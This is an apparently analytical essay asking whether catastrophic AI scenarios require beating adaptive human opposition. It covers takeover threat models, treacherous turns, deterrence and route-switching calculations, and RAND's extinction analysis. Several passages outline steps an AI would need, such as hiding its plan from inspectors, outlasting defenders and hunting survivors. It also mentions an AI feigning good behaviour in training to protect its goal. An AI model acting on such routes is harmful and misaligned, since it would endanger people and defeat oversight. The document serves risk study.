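# Whether catastrophic AI scenarios require prevailing against adaptive human opposition

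## What does it mean to say that an AI must beat human opposition?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement concerns AI agents, which are programs, usually built on large language models, that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Agents have become good at writing software and doing research. Some sceptics accept this and expect agents to improve, but deny that these skills lead to disaster. They say that an AI that tried to harm humanity would face people who notice what it is doing, change their plans and fight back.

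Catastrophe here means any of three outcomes: mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or extinction. *Adaptive opposition* means people, institutions or their tools that notice a threat and change their behaviour to defeat it. The sceptical claim, that AI's weakness against such opposition limits how much harm it can do, will go by the name of the *adversarial bound*. The full argument has to be pieced together from several writers, and it runs roughly like this:

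1. Current AI learns best where tasks hold still and someone can check the results.
2. It is weaker against opponents who adapt.
3. Catastrophe requires defeating such opponents.
4. So digital competence alone is not enough to cause a catastrophe.

The first two premises are about machines, and experiments can provide fairly direct evidence about them. Premise 3 says that every route to catastrophe contains at least one *contested step*, a step that succeeds only if someone actively trying to stop it is defeated. A route is a sequence of events by which AI could cause a catastrophe. A single plausible route without a contested step would make the premise false.

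The argument also has a smaller gap. "Weaker" in premise 2 has to mean too weak to win, but an AI could be much worse at poker than at algebra and still beat everyone at the table. Assuming the sceptics can close that gap, the remaining question is whether premise 3 is true.

### Locks and guards

Suppose a burglar wants to get into a warehouse. A locked door is a static obstacle. However good the lock is, the burglar can study it, fail, and find the same lock there the next day. A guard who changes the lock after every attempt is an adapting opponent, because the guard learns from each failure and makes the burglar's knowledge out of date. Sometimes there is no opponent at all, because the door is open and nobody minds who walks in.

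Real defences tend to mix locks and guards. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He lists several possible obstacles to such an AI. Tighter security around its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, is a lock. Cheap language models that continually check the AI's messages for signs of malice are closer to a guard, but only if someone revises them once the AI has learned what they miss. Premise 2 concerns guards. An AI that is bad at dealing with guards may still be excellent at getting past locks, which provide a great deal of the world's protection.

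### Why AI might be weak against people who adapt

The clearest source for premises 1 and 2 is Ankit's essay *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, which the newsletter Latent Space published in February 2026. Ankit compares chess with poker. Both chess players see the whole board, the best move does not depend on who the opponent is, and a program can improve by playing against itself. Poker players hide their cards, so each has to work out what the others believe, and opponents can exploit any habit they notice. He places coding, formal proof and translation near the chess end, because the rules are fixed and nobody is trying to counter the model, and litigation, trading and negotiation near the poker end. Difficulty is a separate matter, since proving theorems is hard without an opponent and haggling over a salary is easy even with one.

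Ankit attributes the problem to what training rewards. Human raters judge a text without seeing how the recipient responds. His example is a message that asks an overworked designer to review some drawings and politely adds "no rush". A rater would like the message, but a colleague who knows the designer would predict that she will put it at the bottom of her pile. This flaw does more damage when the recipient is hostile. A model told to bargain hard will do so in the same way every time, so a human can try a bluff or an extreme opening offer, see how it reacts, and exploit the pattern. He doubts that greater intelligence would fix this, because the model must first recognise that a friendly-looking exchange is a contest, and because skilled negotiators seldom write down the thinking that matters.

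However, Ankit's best example, the poker program Pluribus, counts against any permanent version of premise 2. Pluribus beat human players by calculating how it would act with every hand it might hold and balancing its bets so that they didn't reveal what it held. So machines can beat adapting humans when their designers build them for it. Ankit proposes training language models among other agents that probe and adapt, and grading them on what happens next. If developers do that, premise 2 gets weaker. The incidents of 2025 and 2026, in which agents met real defenders, already give some evidence of how well the premise holds. The essay doesn't help assess premise 3, because it is about jobs and bargaining, which always involve another party.

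Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) express a similar complaint mathematically in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. By "solipsistic" they mean that developers train AI as if the world did not react to it. In the standard formalism, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and it does not depend on the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions). But once developers release the system, people and other programs observe its policy and adjust to it. The probabilities then depend on the policy, so performance in training no longer reliably predicts performance in the world.

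They go on to say when such a system undermines itself. Let θ stand for the system's adjustable parameters, J for its performance after release, and πⱼ for the behaviour of each other actor j. As θ changes, J changes by

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ) · (dπⱼ/dθ)

The first term is the direct gain from a better policy if everyone else behaves as before. The second is the effect of their reactions. When those reactions harm the system enough, the second term outweighs the first, and changes that raise the system's score in training lower its performance in the world. This is one of the most precise statements of premise 2 that anyone has offered.

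The result also depends on other actors responding. If nobody reacts, the second term is zero and the system keeps all of the direct gain. Trivedi and colleagues assume a response, which is reasonable for markets and courts, and prove what follows from that assumption. They do not try to show that every harmful act meets a response, and they note that AI developers can change a model in days, while institutions need months or years.

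Trivedi and colleagues respond to the objection that a capable enough AI would simply predict people's reactions. They argue that forecasts of markets and epidemics change the behaviour they forecast, and that modelling an opponent who is modelling you leads to a regress that has to be cut off somewhere. This seems to answer claims of perfect foresight, but it is less reassuring because the defenders face the same regress, so the staff who protect a power grid cannot fully predict an AI that is predicting them.

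In one of the paper's examples of harm, three rival reservation systems in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants, and hundreds of people are unable to dine. In another, radiologists who work alongside diagnostic AI gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes. The actors adapt to one another in both cases, but nobody is trying to stop the harm, so the AI systems have nobody to beat. These harms are small, but if large ones can come about in the same way, premise 3 is false. It is odd that the paper with the best formal support for premise 2 also contains counterexamples of this kind.

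### The limits of long-range planning

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) makes a different argument, based on how far ahead anyone can usefully plan. Sophisticated weather models are much better than simple ones over a few days but hardly better over a long enough period, because small uncertainties grow until the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of companies and countries, where so many people interact that elaborate strategies of move and counter-move stop being useful. On this view, an AI would be much better as an engineer than as a chief executive.

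They support this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If raw mental power decided long contests, we would expect firms to pick their leaders from the very top of the range. The evidence is suggestive, but it compares people with other people, so we can infer little from it about a machine far outside the human range.

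Their second point matters more for the adversarial bound. They say the relevant contest is between an AI that pursues long-term goals and humans helped by AI systems with short-term ones. They imagine two firms, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second would have much of an edge. A footnote in the same essay gives some reason for caution. Teams of humans and chess engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped once engines improved further, presumably because the humans no longer added anything. They also wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, had worked very little outside games and other simple settings. But according to an editor's note to Ankit's essay, developers were applying it to mathematics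 and code by 2026, though this work was still early and had not spread far beyond such tasks.

Barak and Edelman take premise 3 from the people they are answering. They say the usual story is a "battle" between AIs and humans, and their essay is about who would win. They explicitly set aside what humans might do to each other with AI. In what they call the loss-of-control scenario, AI systems end up destroying much or all of humanity, so losing control and dying out become nearly the same event.

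### Is there always a fight?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closer than any of these writers to arguing for premise 3. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book for Understanding AI, he accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence but thinks the weakest part of the argument is the step from there to the power to kill everyone. He argues that chess players begin with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI, meaning one that acts outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it, would begin with far fewer resources than the governments and companies that want to keep their power. Those institutions could also ask other AIs for help, much as a chess player losing to an engine could run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends. Lee therefore thinks the relevant comparison is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best.

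One sceptic in the discussion of *The Bullseye Framework* on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further and holds that an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant field to conquer the world. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, makes a related objection, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of treating understanding the world and acting on it as the same thing. This is an objection to the conclusion in line 4, since an agent can know how to do something without being in a position to do it.

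Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose badly, and Kraus quotes their comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats this step as the strongest in the book, though another reader finds it the weakest. All of them are arguing about the outcome of a fight. This is probably why premise 3 has had so little scrutiny, since someone who is sure the AI would win has no particular reason to ask whether it would need to.

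The book's own story only partly fits the picture of an AI beating human opposition. Its fictional AI, Sable, starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible, and he may be right, but then the dispute is about whether people would identify their attacker, which they must do before they can fight back against it.

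Two terms from the older literature describe ways an AI could make the fight easier or postpone it. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. A *treacherous turn* is an AI's switch from cooperation to open defiance once it expects to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known scenario has both. As Lee recounts it in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an AI secretly manufactures tiny robots, spreads them across the globe, and sets them all to work at a chosen moment. Lee objects that building such machines would take years of trial and error and a lot of human help. Bostrom answers that a clever enough designer would choose designs that work without much testing.

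A reply under the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* suggests why an AI would behave well until then. An AI that had picked up a long-term goal of its own during training would try to score well, since good scores keep the training process from altering the goal.

### How much victory each outcome needs

Mass death means that a large part of humanity dies but some people survive. One example is a pandemic started by the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. Whoever releases the pathogen has to get past laboratory security and screening, perhaps only once. Doctors and governments will then adapt and may well beat the disease, but hundreds of millions of people could die before they do.

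Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. It could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seek power by force or stealth, and this could involve a fight. But people could also lose control without any AI defeating them or seeking power. Companies and governments could hand one decision after another to AI because each handover saves money, until nobody left on the staff could run the bank or the electricity grid without it.

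Extinction requires far more, because nobody can be left alive. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to reach submarine crews, remote islands and people in bunkers, many of whom would by then know that something was hunting them and act accordingly. Researchers at RAND have examined how hard that would be. Premise 3 is most plausible for extinction, but a successful sceptical argument about extinction would still show very little about the pandemic or the bank.

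## How does resistance change the odds of success?

An AI is much less likely to succeed if it has to beat alert defenders five times in a row than if it has to beat them once, and much more likely to succeed if it can fail a hundred times and try again. Simple probability calculations show how large these differences are. Nobody has measured the probabilities for a real route to catastrophe, so the numbers below are illustrative.

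### Winning several times in a row

Suppose that a route contains k contested steps and that the AI wins each of them with probability p. If the steps are independent, it wins all of them with probability

p^k

If an AI must succeed at all five steps of a plan, and its chance of success at each step, p, is an illustrative 0.5, its overall chance is about 3%. Someone who thinks an AI would be evenly matched with its opponents at every stage should therefore expect it to fail, and the adversarial bound is most convincing in this case. But if p is 0.9, the AI succeeds 59% of the time, so the bound depends heavily on how weak the AI is.

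The formula also shows what premise 3 commits the sceptic to. If a route has no contested steps, k is zero and p^0 is 1 whatever p is, so the AI's weakness against opponents does not reduce the risk. The route may still fail, for example because a pathogen is not contagious enough, but not because anyone resisted.

Independence is a strong assumption. An AI that has fooled a company's security team has shown that it is good at fooling people, and it may have picked up the passwords it needs for the next step. Suppose the defenders are equally likely to be careless throughout, in which case the AI wins each step with probability 0.9, or alert throughout, in which case it wins each with probability 0.1. Each step taken alone still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance of winning all five is about 30%, roughly ten times the 3% it would be if the steps were independent. Nearly all the successes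 come from the case where the defenders are careless.

### Trying again

Sometimes the AI needs only one success. If it makes n independent attempts, each with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an AI has an illustrative 1% chance of success on each attempt, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. This holds only if failed attempts don't set the AI back and the defence stays the same throughout, as a lock does.

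Human defenders can learn from each attempt and make the next less likely to succeed. Suppose an AI's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each later attempt is 10% less likely to succeed than the one before (0.9%, 0.81% and so on). These chances add up to only 10% even over endless attempts, and the chance of at least one success never rises above about 9.5%. This is probably the best formal argument for taking adaptive opposition seriously, because a patient attacker would be almost certain to succeed eventually if the defenders didn't learn. The ceiling depends on how fast the defenders learn compared with how good the AI's first attempt was. If each attempt is only 1% less likely to succeed than the last, the ceiling rises to 63%.

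Defenders can learn only from the failures they see. If an AI rehearses on its own copy of the target's software, they learn nothing, while the AI may learn from its mistakes. There may also be a limit to what defenders can learn, perhaps because some employee will always open the wrong attachment. If the AI's chance of success per attempt stops falling at 0.1%, a thousand further attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance approaches 100% as attempts continue. But defenders may also manage to shut the AI down. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a shutdown, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is about 9.2%, even if the defence never improves.

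Correlation made the chain more likely to succeed, but it makes at least one success in a series of repeated attempts less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the target has a certain flaw, that each attempt works 10% of the time if the flaw exists, and that none works if it doesn't. Each attempt still has a 1% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is now only 10%. For the same reason, attempts by a thousand copies of one model, with the same blind spots, may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

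### Racing the response

An AI may not need to defeat the defenders if the harm is complete before they do anything useful. Let T be the time the harm takes. Let the response time, which runs from the start of the attack until defenders act effectively against it, follow an exponential distribution with mean M. The harm then finishes first with probability

e^(−T/M)

If people take an average of 4 days to stop the harm, an illustrative figure, harm that takes 3 days is completed before they stop it 47% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for harm that takes 30 days.

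An exponential distribution means that defenders are as likely to respond in the first hour as in any later hour that the attack is still going on. That is probably wrong both early and late in an attack. Early on, defenders may not know that anything has happened. If two days pass before anyone notices and the response takes another 4 days on average, the three-day harm is completed before the response 78% of the time.

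Some responses never start. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the defenders have blamed the wrong culprit, or that the attack has disabled the systems they need, so that the mean response time is 100 days instead of 4. The chance that the thirty-day harm succeeds then rises from less than 0.1% to about 7.5%. Nearly all the risk from slow harms comes from these breakdowns, so even a carefully measured typical response time is poor evidence about that risk.

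### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the world's protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a disaster from starting. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale once people can see the damage. Resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild if it does grow that large. They write the chance that a given danger causes extinction as

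p = c · g · e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past the response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience. With illustrative values of 20%, 30% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.3%, but the chance of a global disaster, which can mean mass death, is 6%.

This formula resembles the chain of contested steps, but it stays correct even when failures are correlated, because g and e are conditional probabilities. These probabilities are hard to estimate. The value of g should be the chance that the response fails once prevention has already failed. An AI that has got past a leading laboratory's security is probably more capable than most, or the people watching it are less competent than most, so g should be higher than a general estimate of how often governments fail to handle emergencies.

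One event can weaken the defence against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion kept planes from using the separate routes for taxiing and take-off that would normally have kept them apart. A regional war could similarly weaken many defences at once by making countries less willing to cooperate. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between layers of defence out of the calculation, but they note that these can help as well as hurt. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the search for a treatment but also hinder terrorists.

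People adapt mostly in the response layer. Prevention combines fixed barriers with people who can adapt. Resilience depends mostly on where people happen to be and how much food they have stored. A submarine crew, for example, could survive a pandemic because it was at sea. The main exception is a danger that deliberately looks for survivors, since it can anticipate their plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include in this group an AI that kills people to stop them from interfering with it. They also class it as a danger that nobody foresees and that probably grows in a few large jumps. This leaves responders few chances to intervene, although blocking even one jump would help a lot.

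They also write that a danger is more likely to get past the response if it makes cooperation harder, looks harmless for a long time or spreads very fast. A pathogen with a long incubation period can look harmless for a long time without outwitting anybody. It spreads while people feel well, before the doctors who would fight it know it exists.

They advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities their money can halve the most times, because halving any of them halves the product. A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid has hit, g is close to 1 and better emergency planning will hardly change it, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and storing food. In these terms, the adversarial bound is a claim that g is small. That claim may be right about many dangers without implying anything about c or about harms as sudden as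 an asteroid.

### Closing one route out of several

The calculations so far have followed a single route to disaster. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that there are several and that each could be sufficient by itself, so blocking one is not enough. The paper responds to critics, who often treat AI risk as a series of events that must all happen: the AI escapes, then gains power, then avoids detection for long enough.

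Choosing whether to multiply probabilities or combine alternatives can decide a risk estimate in advance. A disaster that needs several conditions together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, while a disaster that any one condition could cause is at least as likely as the most likely of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, in which the risk depends on several conditions all holding, with Nate Soares's view that any of several conditions could cause an existential catastrophe. It adds that real cases mix both kinds, so a disaster might happen if two conditions are both met or if a third is met on its own.

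In an illustrative case, three independent routes to catastrophe have chances of 10%, 2% and 3%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97), or 14.4%. Defenders then cut the chance of the most dangerous route to 1%.

| Illustrative chance of success | Before | Route A defended | AI moves its effort to route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Route B | 2% | 2% | 6% |
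| Route C | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| At least one route | 14.4% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

If nothing else changes, the defenders have removed more than half of the risk. If the AI can shift its effort from route A to route B and raise B's chance of success to 6%, it reverses a little under half of that reduction. The defence was still worth having, but someone who looked only at route A would think it had worked almost perfectly.

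Independence matters less here than it did for the chain. The original total ranges from 10%, if the three routes only ever succeed together, to 15%, if no two can. Some overlap seems likely. Sotala says his own scenarios are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power could also find a sudden way to get more.

Overlap between routes matters much more when the list is long. Twenty independent routes at 3% each give a total of 46%, so adding routes can produce a high total even when each one is unlikely. But if all twenty require an AI that seeks power, and there is only a one in ten chance that such an AI will exist, the total can't exceed 10%. A pessimist can therefore inflate the total by counting variations on one route as separate routes, much as a sceptic can make a chain look very unlikely by dividing it into more steps.

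### When could an AI switch routes?

The 9.7% in the table applies only if the AI pursues the outcome by any available route, finds out that route A is blocked, has the skills for route B, and is still free to act after its first attempt. Some routes meet these conditions much better than others.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI would not need to be better than humans at everything to be dangerous. It might need only one "crucial capability", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. This makes danger possible earlier than many people assume, but an AI with only one such skill has few alternatives, so defenders who block its single route may stop it completely. A general superintelligence is harder to stop because it could presumably use whichever skill the remaining routes need.

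Other routes to catastrophe don't depend on anyone choosing them over an alternative. In what Sotala calls the gradual takeover, people hand decisions to AI because doing so is profitable. No AI chose this route instead of releasing a pathogen, so stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders shouldn't speed up the handover or change its likelihood.

Similarly, containment measures work against an AI that tries to escape, but they make no difference if people release it deliberately. Sotala lists several reasons why they might. The AI's owners may be losing to competitors, think that it is safe, or believe it has a moral right to freedom. A dying person might release it in the hope of a cure. An AI could even be in charge without leaving confinement, if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

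Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, show where defenders could act so that switching would not help. They use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers developed for problems such as nuclear power plant safety. It starts from the disaster and works backwards through "and" gates, where every condition below must hold, and "or" gates, where one is enough. Near the top of their tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

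1. A superintelligent AI can come about through repeated self-improvement.
2. Somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Most of the alternatives are different ways of meeting these conditions. For example, an AI can be uncontained because it tricked its gatekeepers or because its developers never tried to contain it. A defence against only one of these possibilities leaves the other open, but a defence that makes any one of the six conditions false blocks every path through the tree. Barrett and Baum's example of a broad measure is a review board that can stop risky projects. It would affect several branches at once, though probably not equally, since a large dedicated project is easier to find than an AI that emerges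 from existing networks.

Only the third and sixth conditions clearly involve resisting an AI, and the third can be met without any resistance. Barrett and Baum also assume, for the sake of analysis, that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who counts that as a catastrophe can drop the last three conditions, which concern only what the AI does with its power.

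They assign no probabilities because they think many of the values are too uncertain. In the part of the tree that shows how safety measures combine, they write "AND/OR?" because they aren't sure which gate is right. The choice of gate can matter more than the exact probabilities. Suppose that two safety measures each fail 10% of the time, independently. The chance that the AI is unsafe is 1% if both must fail, but 19% if one failure is enough.

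The tree covers only AIs that improve themselves into superintelligence and gain a decisive strategic advantage. It leaves out a plague started by a much weaker AI, so a defence that blocks every path through the tree could still fail to stop such a plague.

### Would the AI try at all?

So far the calculations have taken for granted that the AI makes the attempt. Resistance can also change whether it does, and this is the subject of Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He assumes an AI that makes plans, cares about their results and looks far enough ahead to benefit from having power. It then compares its best plan for takeover with its best harmless alternative. A simplified version of his account is that the AI attempts a takeover if

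P · (A − I) − (1 − P) · F > S

P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success. A is how much it values the world after a successful takeover (Carlsmith calls this ambition), and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing (inhibition). F is how bad it would find a failed attempt, and S is how good it finds the harmless alternative.

Carlsmith's main point is that classic arguments for AI risk, such as Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, assume that takeover would be very easy and possible by many routes. If the probability of success, P, is close to 1, it no longer matters how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, the AI can find one that breaks none of its inhibitions, so I no longer matters either. The decision then depends only on whether A is greater than S, and even a slight preference for having more power would be enough. Bostrom imagines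 an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith points out that this plan would look much worse if it carried even a 1% risk of the AI being shut down and losing the paperclip.

Once takeover is difficult, the other terms matter again. Suppose, for illustration, that A − I is 100, F is 100 and S is 60. The AI should then try only if P is above 80%. Defenders who reduce P from 90% to 70% therefore deter this AI from trying at all, so on this view resistance can protect people even if it is never tested.

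The number of routes also affects the AI's decision. If there are many, an AI trained not to lie can look for one that doesn't quite count as lying by its own definition. If the only routes involve hacking data centres or deceiving people, fairly crude training against hacking and deception might cover them all. The classic argument therefore depends on the assumption that there are many routes, which is also what makes switching between them easy. Someone who rejects that assumption should also expect closing routes to be more effective than the 9.7% in the table suggests.

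In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett goes further and argues that even an easy takeover may not be worth it, because war is wasteful and an AI could earn money lawfully and buy an enormous number of paperclips. He also expects other AIs to resist, including some that don't share human values. He concedes that his argument doesn't address a peaceful and lawful handover of control. Another commenter thinks AIs would place almost no value on the harmless alternative, which would make S close to zero. With the illustrative numbers above, the AI would then try whenever P was over 50%.

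S could be lower still. Sotala imagines several AIs, each of which suspects that another will soon become more powerful. The longer one of them prepares, the more likely a rival is to act first, so it may act despite low odds because waiting would lower them further. If the harmless alternative is worth −60 to such an AI, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 20%. This weakens the idea that resistance deters, because rivalry and the threat of being replaced could push weak AIs into attempts they expect to lose.

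In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were extremely fast. He thinks people may be able to avoid this, but his hope depends heavily on other powerful AIs helping to keep the first one in check, and the AIs' failures could be correlated. If an AI and its monitor each had a 10% chance of turning against their owners, the chance of both doing so would be 1% if their failures were independent, but up to 10% if similar training had given them similar goals.

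How much deterrence matters also depends on which outcome people are trying to avoid. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to cause a disaster that kills at least ten million people, which is much less power than an AI would need to dominate the world. An AI that attacks too early and loses counts as a failure in any calculation of the odds of takeover, but it may still have caused a disaster on that scale.

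## Which catastrophes require repeated wins against alert defenders?

The adversarial bound is most convincing for goals that an AI can reach only by winning repeatedly, such as killing everyone, winning an open war, or holding power over people who keep resisting.

### Killing everyone

The most direct study of whether an AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis.

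The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and did not count disasters that left survivors. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people often describe as threats to human existence.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they would be too few to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Billions might die, but some people would survive and could rebuild.

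Vermeer thinks engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would still have to reach them. The report's authors concluded, in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens*, that they could not tell whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out. Vermeer sounds slightly more worried in the magazine, where he calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

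The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer says that releasing a smaller weight of them than the plastic people make each year could leave the planet uninhabitable. The report calls such deliberate heating a true extinction threat, but leaves open what an AI would contribute to it.

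The nuclear verdict depends on the size and spread of the human population, and it would hold even if nobody resisted. It is a good reason to doubt that nuclear war would cause extinction, but it is not evidence for the adversarial bound. In the climate scenario, people can resist only before the gases are released. International monitors would have to miss an enormous chemical programme, but after the release the AI would not need to outwit anyone. The pathogen scenario is the only one in which the AI faces people who keep adapting until the end.

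The RAND team also concluded that an AI would need all four of these to cause extinction by any of these methods: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although he thinks somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to. He therefore opposes halting AI development and would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the gases, watch for pandemics more closely and fund AI safety research.

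We can turn the RAND analysis into a list of contested steps. To kill everyone, an AI would probably have to

1. gain control of laboratories, factories or weapons that their owners guard,
2. hide its plan from inspectors and intelligence agencies,
3. do the harm before doctors and governments contain it,
4. find and kill the people who have isolated themselves, and
5. keep its own power supply and machines working while survivors try to destroy them.

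The last two steps conflict with the third. If the AI kills most people quickly, it also kills the technicians who run the power stations and data centres it depends on, and according to the RAND report, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down. The AI would then be unable to pursue the survivors. It could avoid this by first building robots to mine, generate electricity and make repairs, but that would be a vast project, and people would have to either not notice it or not object.

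ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed review of the possible causes, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), reaches similar conclusions about the methods. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he reports that researchers disagree about engineered pathogens. One pair calls extinction from them extremely unlikely, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that a nuclear war would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. That effect matters because the RAND researchers also say an attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single one would have to kill everyone.

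A nuclear war that left survivors could still kill an enormous number of people. One model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates over five billion deaths from a war between Russia and the United States, though another team predicts much less severe effects on the climate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one level of harm is not evidence for the next. An AI that could wreck every major institution would still need a way to kill the survivors.

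### The last survivors

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, puts the minimum viable population lower, at 100 to 1,000 people with enough of each sex. She finds extinction "fairly unlikely" with 800,000 survivors, even if the disaster also destroyed much of the infrastructure and changed the climate for a while. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Below that, failed harvests and natural disasters could kill the remaining groups.

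Rodriguez's argument relies on the survivors being scattered across many groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is about 45%. But she doubts that a group of 100,000 would be so likely to disappear.

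Many survivors would not know how to live without shops and electricity. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But she estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their food. Stored goods might give everyone else between a year and a decade to learn. She calls her analysis a first step, and some of it draws on popular books and a few interviews, so the thresholds are rough.

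They also assume that the disaster eventually stops. An AI that hunted survivors could attack all the groups at once, and their fates would no longer be independent. Its chance of killing everyone would depend heavily on whether it could try more than once. If it had a single chance to destroy each of 800 groups, it would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time to have an even chance of destroying them all. But if it could search repeatedly, and each search killed 90% of those remaining, 800,000 survivors would fall to 80 after four searches. Survivors would presumably learn to hide better after each search, as the defenders in the earlier calculations learned from each attack.

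Hiding is also risky. Rodriguez worries that groups might avoid each other for fear of infection and stay too small to recover. Isolation that protects them from a pathogen could therefore contribute to their extinction, even if the AI never found them.

### Winning an open war

In an open war, people know that an AI is attacking them. They would try to cut off electricity and network connections to its data centres, and the AI would have to survive these attempts long enough to seize or build weapons. It would have to keep those weapons supplied from mines, factories and ports that its enemies could bomb. It would also have to defeat armies that changed their tactics after each loss, and stop neutral countries and other AIs from joining the fight against it.

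All of these are contested steps, and most recur throughout the war. Even an AI that planned better than any general would need fuel and ammunition. Lee's point that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments is strongest here, because a war gives governments time to use what they have. But the AI's resources might grow during the war, and Lee's comparison would not apply if the AI already ran a country's factories and weapons when the war began.

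*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a ruling group of AI systems divides humanity, and people who accept its rule fight a global war against people who reject it. The side loyal to the AI systems wins with their help, after a large part of humanity has died. The scenario is little evidence of whether AI could defeat a united humanity, since human soldiers fight on the AI systems' side.

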